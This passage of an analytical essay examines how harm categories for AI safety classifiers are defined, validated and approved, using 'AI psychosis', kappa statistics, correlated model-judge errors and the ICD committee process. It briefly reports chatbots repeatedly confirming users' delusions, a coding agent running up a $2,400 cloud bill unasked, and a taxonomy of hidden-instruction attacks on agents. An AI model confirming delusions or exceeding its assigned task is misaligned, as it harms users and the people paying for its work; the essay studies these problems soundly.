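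A category for biological weapons doesn't cover the same cases, since a laboratory could build a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. If a reviewer deletes the word "mirror", the category describes an organism that spreads and kills, which is an old fear. But the usual response to an outbreak relies heavily on immunity, and that response might fail against a mirror bacterium. Scientists are therefore urging each other not to build one. This makes mirror life the best candidate of the three for a new harm, even though it has never hurt anyone.

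AI-generated child abuse imagery is a more ordinary case. People can confirm that the images exist, so the category is not an artefact. When an image alters a photograph of a real child, deleting "AI-generated" from the description leaves a familiar harm to that child, which belongs naturally in a category such as Llama Guard 3's Child Sexual Exploitation. Other images depict no real child, and the reasons for acting against them are different. For example, they may feed demand for abuse, and they can send investigators looking for a victim who doesn't exist.

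An operator may want to remove and report both images of real victims and generated images, which is a good reason to keep them in one category. The definition should then mention both, because a labeller who thinks only of real victims would leave some images out. The use of image generation matters more for detection. Software that matches images against known files cannot recognise a newly generated picture, so the operator needs another tool even if the category stays the same.

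"AI psychosis" is harder to classify. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the term in quotation marks but reports that psychologists want safeguards for vulnerable users. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that, until recently, the evidence consisted of individual case reports and simulated conversations. Then clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who had seen more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. They found that AI psychosis was rare. Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026) reports that 61% of the cases they found involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

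The study makes a pure artefact unlikely. But medical records mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or someone asked, and someone then wrote it down. Staff may ask more questions when an illness is new and unexplained, which would raise the share of first episodes among the records that mention chatbots. Younger patients may also use chatbots more.

The name seems to cover at least two situations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. By contrast, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and later discussed deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks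 he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs. He recovered after hospital treatment, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but the support is weak. First episodes of mania often occur at about the man's age, and mania can itself cause someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot. His diagnosis was also mania, so "psychosis" describes his delusions better than his illness.

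Both situations involve a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. A human companion can do the same, and psychiatrists have long known of delusions that two close people share. On this evidence, AI psychosis is probably an old harm by a new means. The name is still a poor one for a safety classifier, which judges conversations rather than patients. With "confirms a user's delusion", a labeller would know what to look for and could apply the label whether or not the user later became ill.

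### Are harm categories found or made?

All four tests depend on there being a right answer for a reviewer to find. Goodman's best-known puzzle shows that the data alone may not supply one. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements lead to different predictions about any emerald first examined after that date.

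Whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the language one starts with. This was Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with blue and green exchanged, someone who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green". A category is projectible if it supports predictions about new cases, and Goodman showed that neither the evidence nor the form of a definition reveals which categories are projectible.

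Harm categories have the same problem. Suppose every manipulative conversation on file is a text chat. These conversations fit the category "manipulates the user", but they would fit just as well in a category that covers any manipulation in text and only threats in voice calls. Both categories give the same result on every case so far, but only the first covers a chatbot that manipulates someone over the phone without threats.

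Goodman's solution was entrenchment. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people should prefer the one whose terms they have used more often in past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that this doesn't solve the puzzle. Entrenchment is certainly awkward for a new category, whose terms haven't been used in past predictions. Like ProGuard's synonym bank, it favours the old taxonomy's vocabulary.

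However, the rule only breaks ties, so a new category can still be preferred if it correctly predicts something that the old one gets wrong. If "engineered isolation" is a good category, the users in question should mention their friends less and less over the following month, which "manipulation" in general doesn't predict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) applies projectibility to the labels used in AI safety tests. It warns that a result may depend on one version of the model, the scoring method or the taxonomy, and that a plain pass-or-fail label doesn't show which of them a change has affected.

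Classifying people, unlike classifying emeralds, may change them. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970, after a few sensational cases. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms that doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and doctors added this to the standard symptoms. Hacking calls this a looping effect, in which a classification changes the people it describes and those changes then alter the classification.

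Doctors later renamed multiple personality disorder Dissociative Identity Disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several separate personalities. Patients also stopped having them. Someone comparing the old and new definitions could therefore have found only a new name at first, but a different condition some years later.

Hacking separates two claims about this history. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers deny this because they think doctors missed the earlier cases, and sceptics deny it because they think there were never any real ones. The second is that in 1955 nobody understood themselves or dealt with their family and doctors as a "multiple", while in 1985 people did. Hacking thinks both camps can accept the second claim.

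The distinction helps with AI psychosis. People may have had delusions about chatbots before the condition had a name. Now that it has one, patients can read about it before they visit a clinic, and clinicians are more likely to ask about it. Another search of Vanderbilt's records might then find more cases even if chatbots were doing no more harm. Hacking describes the same uncertainty about autism. An early count in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 cases per 10,000, and later American surveys of children found 57. Researchers debated how much of the difference came from wider definitions and greater alertness. The rise in obesity doesn't raise the same doubt, because people can be weighed without a diagnosis. The nearest equivalent for AI psychosis would be a regular count, using a fixed definition, of conversations in which a chatbot confirms a delusion.

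Philosophers dispute how far looping sets people apart from other things we classify. Hacking once argued that "human kinds" have histories totally unlike those of copper or tigers, and Cooper (2004) set out to refute him in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*. By the time of his British Academy lecture, *Kinds of People* (2006), Hacking had given up the idea of a distinct class of human kinds, but he kept the looping effect. Beyer (2025) extends the effect to new kinds such as AI companions and virtual therapists in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*.

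Adding a category for mirror life to a safety classifier may change what biologists decide to build, though it won't change the chemistry of a bacterium. Users may describe their own conversations differently once there is a category for manipulative ones, and people who want to avoid a block will rephrase their requests.

Hacking also notes in his lecture that finding earlier examples of a contested condition makes it seem more genuine, which is a reason for caution about the test that deletes the means. Someone who compares AI psychosis to older shared delusions may be right about the resemblance, but the comparison also gives the new term some of the older diagnosis's authority.

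In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) focus more on what a category makes visible or hides than on whether it is real. Each category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and dangerous, but not necessarily bad. In one of their examples, British records for 1650 simply list seven people who starved. By 1930 the official classification treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. The physical cause of death was the same, but classifying a child's death as homicide also meant that somebody was to blame.

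Names for chatbot harms assign blame in a similar way. "AI psychosis" draws attention to the user's illness, while "confirms a user's delusion" draws it to the product. A company, a doctor and a bereaved family might each prefer a different name for the same conversations. Bowker and Star also recommend regularly checking what a classification leaves in its "other" categories. Reviewers can't do this if a safety classifier has no such category.

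Harm categories are partly discovered and partly chosen. Facts about the world determine whether a group of cases supports predictions, although those facts can change when people learn the category's name. People choose where to draw the category's boundary and which side of the event its name describes.

### Why a pattern alone is not enough

The choice to treat a group of cases as harmful needs a separate argument. It can be set out in five steps:

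1. Anyone who adds a harm category to a list claims that its cases share a feature and that this feature warrants a response, such as a block, a warning or a review.
2. Patterns in data are evidence about whether the cases share a feature.
3. Whether the feature warrants a response is a judgement of value. It depends on what an operator ought to protect people from, and on how much inconvenience to everyone else the protection is worth.
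4. Patterns in data cannot settle a judgement of value by themselves.
5. So a pattern alone cannot establish a harm category.

The fourth step is the most important, and people often leave it out. Suppose a cluster contains conversations in which a chatbot encourages adults to leave a strict religious community and stop seeing everyone in it. Reviewers would disagree about whether this is isolation or help. Part of the disagreement may be factual, since it matters whether the community mistreats its members and how people fare after they leave. But two reviewers could agree on all of that and still disagree about how to weigh an adult's independence against their family ties, and collecting more conversations of the same kind wouldn't settle that disagreement.

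Patterns still matter because we can use them to reject a proposed category whose cases have nothing in common, or to show that a feature leads to injuries people already care about. But a harm category doesn't always need a pattern of past cases, as the example of mirror life shows. We can easily judge that the organism would be terrible, and waiting for cases would be absurd.

One objection is that a classifier can make the value judgement too, because models have learned human values from an enormous amount of human writing. The objection has some merit, since Claude could flag most financial fraud even when its training data for the task contained no examples of it.

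But a model's judgement may not follow the values people give it. Reynolds cites a benchmark by Alloula and colleagues in which models acting as judges received modified definitions of safety. Applying these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the models' predictions, but on average the models changed 5%. When the researchers presented the same rules as neutral classification, the models became more than twice as responsive. This suggests that the models could interpret the rules but still relied on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

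A supporter of the objection could reply that this stubbornness shows the models do have values. If so, they are the values a company's training produced, and they may not change when a community changes its mind. Models also have the least to learn from when a harm is new, because people haven't yet decided what they think about it.

Even if a model's values were excellent, a pattern alone wouldn't be enough, because the model would still be combining it with a judgement of value. The objection is about whether a person has to make that judgement, which depends on who is entitled to make it.

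A different objection is that fact and value cannot be separated in a word like "harm". Philosophers call words such as "cruel" thick concepts because they describe an action and condemn it at once. If we removed the condemnation from "cruel", we might be unable to say which actions the remaining description covered. If "harm" works this way, the two claims in the first step are one claim. Bowker and Star's work supports the objection. They argue that ethical and political values run through every information system, so the pattern depends on earlier choices about which conversations to collect and what to ask about them.

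This objection is largely right, but it strengthens the conclusion. If every pattern already contains value judgements, then no pattern establishes a harm category without them. The objection does undermine the arrangement in which a machine supplies neutral facts and a committee adds the values at the end. A committee that sees only the finished cluster has accepted the earlier choices without examining them, so it also needs to know how the data and the question were chosen.

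Reviewers can often separate description from condemnation well enough. People with different values can check a conversation to see whether "the chatbot told the user five times not to answer a friend's messages", but they can't check "the chatbot manipulated the user" in the same way. If reviewers agree on the plain description and disagree about the response, they know that their disagreement is about values. Aegis 2.0 adds nine fine-grained categories to its twelve core ones, and one of them, Immoral/Unethical, has no description left to check once the condemnation is removed.

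## Testing a proposed category before it is used

Suppose reviewers have read the conversations behind "engineered isolation from friends", agreed that they share a feature, and found no listed category that covers them. The operator still doesn't know what a classifier detects when it prints that label. It may be detecting isolation or long conversations with unhappy people. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its users want to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities nobody can observe directly. A tester works out how the quality should relate to other things, then checks whether the test scores show those relationships.

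*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to computer systems. One of its examples is software in the US healthcare system that picks patients for extra care, using predicted treatment costs to measure need. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so even perfect cost predictions would have understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black.

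Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Their scheme translates into five practical checks for a harm category, though one concerns reliability more than validity.

| Check | What it tests | Applied to "engineered isolation" |
|---|---|---|
| A written definition with boundary cases | Whether the wording captures the whole concept and nothing else | Is helping someone leave a violent partner included? |
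| Agreement among independent labellers | Whether different people apply the wording alike | Do strangers to the project sort the same chats the same way? |
| Little overlap with existing categories | Whether the category measures something separate | Does it pick out the same chats as "manipulation"? |
| A link to injury or loss | Whether the label predicts something outside the definition | Do these users lose touch with their friends? |
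| Error rates across groups of users | Who bears the mistakes | Does it wrongly flag people with hostile families more often? |

### A definition that people and classifiers can apply

A first draft might read: "In a conversation, the chatbot repeatedly urges the user to cut contact with people close to them, and the user has not described mistreatment by those people." This excludes helping someone leave a violent partner. It also excludes a single remark such as "you can always talk to me instead", because of the word "repeatedly". But the lonely user's chats may stretch over weeks with one such remark in each, and the draft would miss them all. To fix this, the operator has to replace "in a conversation" with a period of time, and then needs a classifier that can read several conversations together. Writing down boundary cases early helps expose problems like this one while the definition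 is still easy to change.

A good definition doesn't guarantee that a classifier will follow it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each post as derogatory or as reclaimed, meaning that the speaker used the word with pride or friendship. None of the eight reliably matched these labels. Adding explicit definitions of the two uses to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

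Llama Guard 3's definition of Hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, so friendly use of a slur within a group should pass. Chance and Chang treated every "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although the model could have flagged a post for something else, such as sexual content. This makes the model's score hard to interpret, but the finding about added definitions comes from models that explained their decisions. An operator can run a similar test on a new category by changing one clause of the definition and counting how many verdicts on the boundary cases change.

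### What kappa measures

Two people who label the same cases will agree on some of them by luck, especially when nearly every case is harmless. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two labellers sort 100 conversations. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 80. They split on the other 10, with each saying yes to five. Their observed agreement, $p_o$, is therefore 0.90. Each says yes to 15 cases, so by chance both would say yes 0.15 × 0.15 of the time and no 0.85 × 0.85 of the time, which adds up to 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

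Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the correction can be large. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. The students agreed 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46.

A high kappa is evidence of reliability, but reliable labellers can still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, connects random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity. If every labeller mistakes sadness for isolation, kappa will be high even though the category is measuring the wrong thing.

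### Three taxonomies that people tested

Published tests of this kind vary greatly in how demanding they are. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested categories for attacks on AI agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) sorted the notes that volunteers add to misleading posts on X. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) classified 547 reports of safety failures by AI coding tools. Two of the three used Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa agreement score for more than two labellers.

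| | Kuang and colleagues | Mohammadi and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the categories | Researchers | GPT-4.1-mini, with researchers merging its labels | Researchers, from papers and reports |
| Number of categories | 9 entry points and 5 effects | 60, then 42 | 33 in the final version |
| Labellers | 20 volunteers | 4 annotators, 3 for each note | 2 annotators, compared with the first author |
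| Cases in the test | 6 for entry points, 5 for effects | 201 notes per annotator | Sets of 30 and 39 reports |
| Kappa | 0.904 and 0.723 | 0.338, then 0.431 | 0.93 and 1.00 |

Kuang and colleagues recruited people with backgrounds in AI or security and didn't show them the intended labels. For each scenario, the volunteers chose either where the hidden instruction entered, such as through a file or a message from another agent, or what damage followed, such as a leak or a deletion. The most common answer was the intended one in all 11 scenarios. This is a fair test of whether outsiders can understand the categories, but a small and easy one. Only six scenarios tested the nine entry-point categories, so at least three of those categories were never the right answer. The scenarios were also representative examples, while the volunteers reported trouble telling similar categories apart, particularly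 messages from other agents and tasks delegated to them.

The Community Notes test is closer to a classifier proposing its own categories, although its categories are mostly topics rather than harms. GPT-4.1-mini read a tenth of the English notes and wrote a short label for each, reusing earlier labels where it could. It produced 118 labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "Medical misinformation" and "Health misinformation". The researchers merged these into 60 categories and asked people to apply them. All three annotators chose the same category for only 17.9% of the notes. After a second round of merging, to 42 categories, that share rose to 28.7% and kappa rose to 0.431.

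Some of this improvement may be automatic, because two people who split between "Health & medical misinformation" and "Vaccine & drug misinformation" agree as soon as both categories become "Health & medicine". Merging also has a drawback, since the final list puts bioweapon misinformation under "Terrorism & extremism" and personal-experience misinformation under "Satire & humour". An operator could keep raising agreement by merging until only one category was left, and couldn't tell from kappa alone when to stop.

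Even with 42 categories, the annotators' majority choice matched the model's label on only 45.9% of the notes. Mohammadi and colleagues then gave the model the fixed list and let it choose a second label, so its final labelling may be better. Still, the result suggests that names that look sensible in a list can be hard to apply to cases. The experts who checked ProGuard's names compared pairs of them for fit, which is much easier than applying them.

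Al Hasan and Biswas began by having people read cases. The first author drafted a list of categories from published research and coded 118 incident reports, then trained two annotators by labelling 100 more with them. The near-perfect kappas came after this training and measure the annotators' agreement with their trainer. They show that colleagues can learn one researcher's reading of the categories, but not that a stranger could get the same reading from the written definitions alone, as a new employee or a guard model would have to. The annotators kept adding codes for cases that fitted nothing on the list, so the taxonomy could still change as they worked through the remaining reports.

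None of the three designs would be enough to test "engineered isolation". A better test would use labellers who had no part in writing the definition, give them only the text, include the boundary cases, and let them answer "none of these". The sample would also need plenty of likely cases, because labellers who see only harmless conversations can agree perfectly without ever using the category.

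### Overlap, losses and unequal errors

Two categories may overlap to the extent that their concepts are related. Isolation is often a form of manipulation, so we would expect those two categories to share many cases. Jacobs and Wallach quote the dilemma that people distrust a new measure if it disagrees with an established one, and don't need it if it agrees exactly. The cases on which the two categories differ therefore deserve the closest reading.

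To link a category to injury or loss, the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a follow-up survey, a complaint or a medical record. Al Hasan and Biswas had this evidence from the start because they used reports that users wrote after something had gone wrong. In one, a coding agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small development project, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. They recorded 170 cases of data loss and 101 security breaches in the 547 reports. However, users are more likely to report losses they notice, and a lonely user may never connect losing touch with friends to using a chatbot.

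Comparing a classifier's error rates across groups requires human labels for each group, because a classifier can flag one group more often without making more mistakes about it. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. But a list of sexual words caught 99.3% of the same sentences, which suggests that many came from sexual pages, so the 95.9% figure is weak evidence of bias against Central Americans as such.

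The students in the same study would have kept 91.3% of the text that guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so this isn't a general error rate either. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, identifies a likely cause of such disagreements. The services rely heavily on words that name a group, so they flag harmless descriptions and replies to hate speech but miss hate that uses coded language. A classifier for isolation could make a similar mistake if it flagged any advice to avoid relatives. Gay teenagers with hostile families would then lose useful answers more often than other users.

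### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose the harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

The same classifier would look excellent in an ordinary test. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, it would flag 475 of the first group and five of the second, so 99% of its flags would be correct. The result is better only because harm is much more common in the test than in real traffic. For half of its flags to be correct in real traffic, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 with no loss of recall.

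Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on the action rule. If a flag blocks the answer, nearly 10,000 people are wrongly refused one. If a flag sends the conversation to a reviewer who spends two minutes on it, the operator pays for about 340 hours of work to find 95 real cases, which might be worthwhile if the harm is grave.

Nobody knows how common the harm in a new category is, and finding out takes a lot of reviewing. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who read 10,000 random conversations would have a 37% chance of finding no cases. Reviewers may be tempted to let the classifier estimate the rate instead.

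### Why a classifier cannot confirm its own category

Suppose the operator does that, and the classifier reports about 10,000 cases of isolation in the first month and 12,000 in the second. These counts cannot confirm that the category is sound or that the problem is growing. A classifier that reacted to sad conversations would also produce a steady stream of flags, and the count would rise whenever more sad people used the product.

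A second measurement can make the circularity harder to see. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures nobody has properly validated gives "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which would hide the flaw they share.

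A classifier's verdicts can influence the data used to test and train it in several ordinary ways. Labellers may see the classifier's verdict before they give their own. Developers may train the next version on what the current one flagged. A test set may contain only flagged conversations, which makes it impossible to measure what the classifier missed. To avoid this circularity, labellers should judge a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which are which. The operator should also compare the results with evidence the classifier never used, such as complaints from users.

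### How much other models add

Having a second model check every flag is an inexpensive way to reduce false alarms, but its value depends almost entirely on how often it repeats the first model's mistakes. If the second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain, along with 90 of the 95 true detections. If it repeated half of the first model's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain.

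Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

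Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert this overlap into a number of independent judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, the effective number is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. A second panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was tested on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Their correlation was 0.60, which makes three judges from three companies equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Individually, the three were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

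Unanimous agreement among models is also weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have matched it more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

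The size of the effect varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

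None of these studies asked models to judge a new harm category, though the safety dataset comes closest. Its "errors" are judgments that differ from human labels, so some may be reasonable disagreements about what is safer. The general result is still hard to dismiss because it recurs across such different tasks.

Guard models often disagree with each other, but this does not show that they are independent, because the disagreement can come from differences in which harms they cover. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that three guard models frequently reached different decisions about the same request or response. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, kappa between pairs of guard models ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, but those models had learned different lists of harms. Among sentences that no older filter had flagged, over two-thirds of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual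 property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Reviewers of a proposed category would all receive the same definition, so much of this disagreement would disappear, while any blind spots from similar training would remain.

Model reviewers are more useful when they disagree, because a split vote identifies a conversation that a person should read and may reveal an ambiguity in the definition. Choosing models that differ in strength seems to help more than choosing models from different companies. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on the safety dataset rose from about 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority vote improved from 67% to 71%. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. For a new category, people would have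 to label those examples first.

The same problem may have affected the study of coding tools before people began labelling the reports. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 reports and used a majority vote of three language models to reduce them to 789, which people then read. If all three models missed some kind of safety problem, no person would have had the chance to name it.

### Disagreements about the concept

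Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure a concept from disputes about what the concept is, which they regard as disputes about values. In the case of COMPAS, for example, journalists showed that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A score generally can't meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Better statistics couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires.

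The check on error rates across groups has the same problem. Suppose isolation occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations on companion apps and 1 of 10,000 on a general assistant. If the classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on both, about 9% of its flags on companion apps would be correct, but fewer than 1% of those on the assistant. The operator could set a stricter threshold for the assistant, but the classifier would then miss more harmful conversations there, so someone has to decide which errors each group of users should bear.

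Kappa measures agreement between labellers, so a high score can't settle a dispute about what a category should cover. Labellers could reach a kappa of 0.9 with a definition of isolation whether or not it included chatbots that encourage adults to leave a strict religious community. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish the broad idea behind a measurement, the precise version of it that researchers adopt, the instrument, and the individual results. They want people from outside the technical field to help debate the concept. A former member of a strict religious community could contribute a great deal to the definition of isolation without knowing how to calculate kappa, but only if consulted before labelling starts.

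## Approval by a standing committee: the ICD and the DSM

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) each have a standing committee that examines new entries before anyone may use them officially. The ICD began in the 1890s as a list of causes of death. The World Health Organization (WHO) now maintains it, and governments and hospitals use its codes for death statistics, patient records and often payment. The current revision, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). The DSM belongs to the American Psychiatric Association, and psychiatrists in the United States use it alongside the ICD.

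### From a public proposal to a national code

Suppose a psychiatrist wants ICD-11 to list "chatbot-reinforced delusions", so that hospitals can count such cases without searching through old notes. She can open an account on WHO's public platform, where anybody may propose a change or comment on one. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) requires her to give her full name and affiliation and declare any conflict of interest. She then writes about 500 words explaining the change, with a description of the condition and references to peer-reviewed papers or official WHO meetings. If the change would affect statistics, she also has to estimate by how much.

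A proposal for a new code should also explain how doctors would code the case if WHO turned it down. This requirement is clever because it makes the psychiatrist find the nearest existing category, probably delusional disorder, and explain what a doctor would lose by using it. WHO returns incomplete proposals. Canada's national health statistics agency, CIHI, offers to check proposals before they go to WHO, through its *ICD-11 change request form*.

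Two committees then review the proposal. The Medical and Scientific Advisory Committee (MSAC) considers whether it is medically sound, and the Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee (CSAC) considers whether the entry would work in a classification that many countries use to compile statistics. In a draft paper on the committees' design, WHO planned to choose about ten experts for the MSAC and required both committees to approve any change that affected the statistical list. Either committee could therefore block such a change, whether because coders had no reliable way to record a real condition or because the science behind a convenient category was poor.

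CSAC's voting members come from WHO's collaborating centres and member states. MSAC's co-chairs may comment in CSAC but not vote. A small group of CSAC's chairs, WHO staff and chosen experts first recommends accepting or rejecting a proposal, and the full committee then tries to reach consensus. It sends its recommendation to WHO, which makes the final decision.

CSAC also has to decide what sort of entry the new condition becomes. WHO derives ICD-11's statistical list from a larger database of medical terms, and calls the boundary between them the "shoreline". "Chatbot-reinforced delusions" would get its own code and be counted separately if it were above the shoreline, while below it the phrase would be a searchable term that leads a doctor to an existing code. A company could likewise keep a useful phrase from a classifier's proposal without creating a category for it.

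How long a change waits depends on how much it would disturb the statistics.

| Change to ICD-11 | Who reviews it | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym in the index | WHO's own staff | At any time |
| A new entry at a finer level than international reporting uses | MSAC, CSAC and the groups for death and illness statistics | Every year |
| A new category at the level used for international reporting | The same committees and groups | Every five years, unless public health needs it urgently |
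| A change to the rules for coding deaths and illnesses | CSAC and the statistics groups | Every ten years |
| A new number for an existing category | Nobody, until the next full revision | With that revision |

Every 28 February, WHO gathers the proposals that need committee review, and CSAC decides on them in October. If the psychiatrist submits hers on 1 March, it will wait almost a year for review to begin and about 19 months for a decision. An approved category may then have to wait for the next five-year release. A 2023 briefing for NCVHS, which advises the American government on health statistics, gives statistical continuity as the reason for this schedule. When cases move from an old code to a new one, the old code's count falls even though nobody's health has changed.

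WHO also rejects any new title that would change what a code means. If a concept is out of date, someone has to propose retiring the entry and adding another under a new code. Meta's researchers kept the same code when they widened Llama Guard 3's Privacy category for images. Under WHO's rule, the wider category would have had a new code, so anyone comparing counts of privacy violations before and after the change would have seen that they measured different things.

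WHO's approval of a category doesn't mean that hospitals start using it. ICD-11 came into effect on 1 January 2022, but WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025) confirms that countries may keep using ICD-10 for as long as necessary, with no penalty for being late. By May 2026, 132 countries had reached some stage of adoption. AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025) reports that Australia was still working out whether to adopt ICD-11 and planned to code some records under both versions as part of that work. *Application Processes for International Classification of Disease (ICD)-11 Update and Revision Proposals*, by Atkinson, Beck and colleagues, estimates that national implementation takes up to two or three years in English-speaking countries and five or six elsewhere. Three of its five authors worked for Pfizer. The declaration of interests matters because a treatment is easier to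 sell when the illness has a code, so drug companies have good reason to learn the procedure.

The committees seem to be selective. According to AIHW, CSAC considered 385 proposals for ICD-11 in 2024 and accepted more than 150. Some of the others may have been postponed rather than rejected, so these figures don't give a rejection rate, but *AIR-BENCH Live* reports even less about its own proposals.

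### Codes for cases that fit nowhere yet

The psychiatrist's patients still need a code while she waits, and ICD-11 has two kinds of residual category for them. Doctors use "unspecified" when the notes lack the information needed to choose a category. They use "other" when the notes are specific but match no entry on the list, so only these cases suggest that the list has a gap.

Safety classifiers would benefit from the same distinction. A reviewer can't tell from Anthropic's "general_harms" or from a refusal with no category whether the system interpreted the case but had no category that fit, or couldn't interpret it. Someone looking for new kinds of harm would want to read the first group and could largely ignore the second.

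Vague records also cause trouble because coders have to make assumptions about them. WHO gives the example of an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Before the ICD's eighth revision, coders assumed that an aneurysm with no stated cause was due to syphilis. A historian who relied on those figures would count syphilis in patients whose doctors had never mentioned it.

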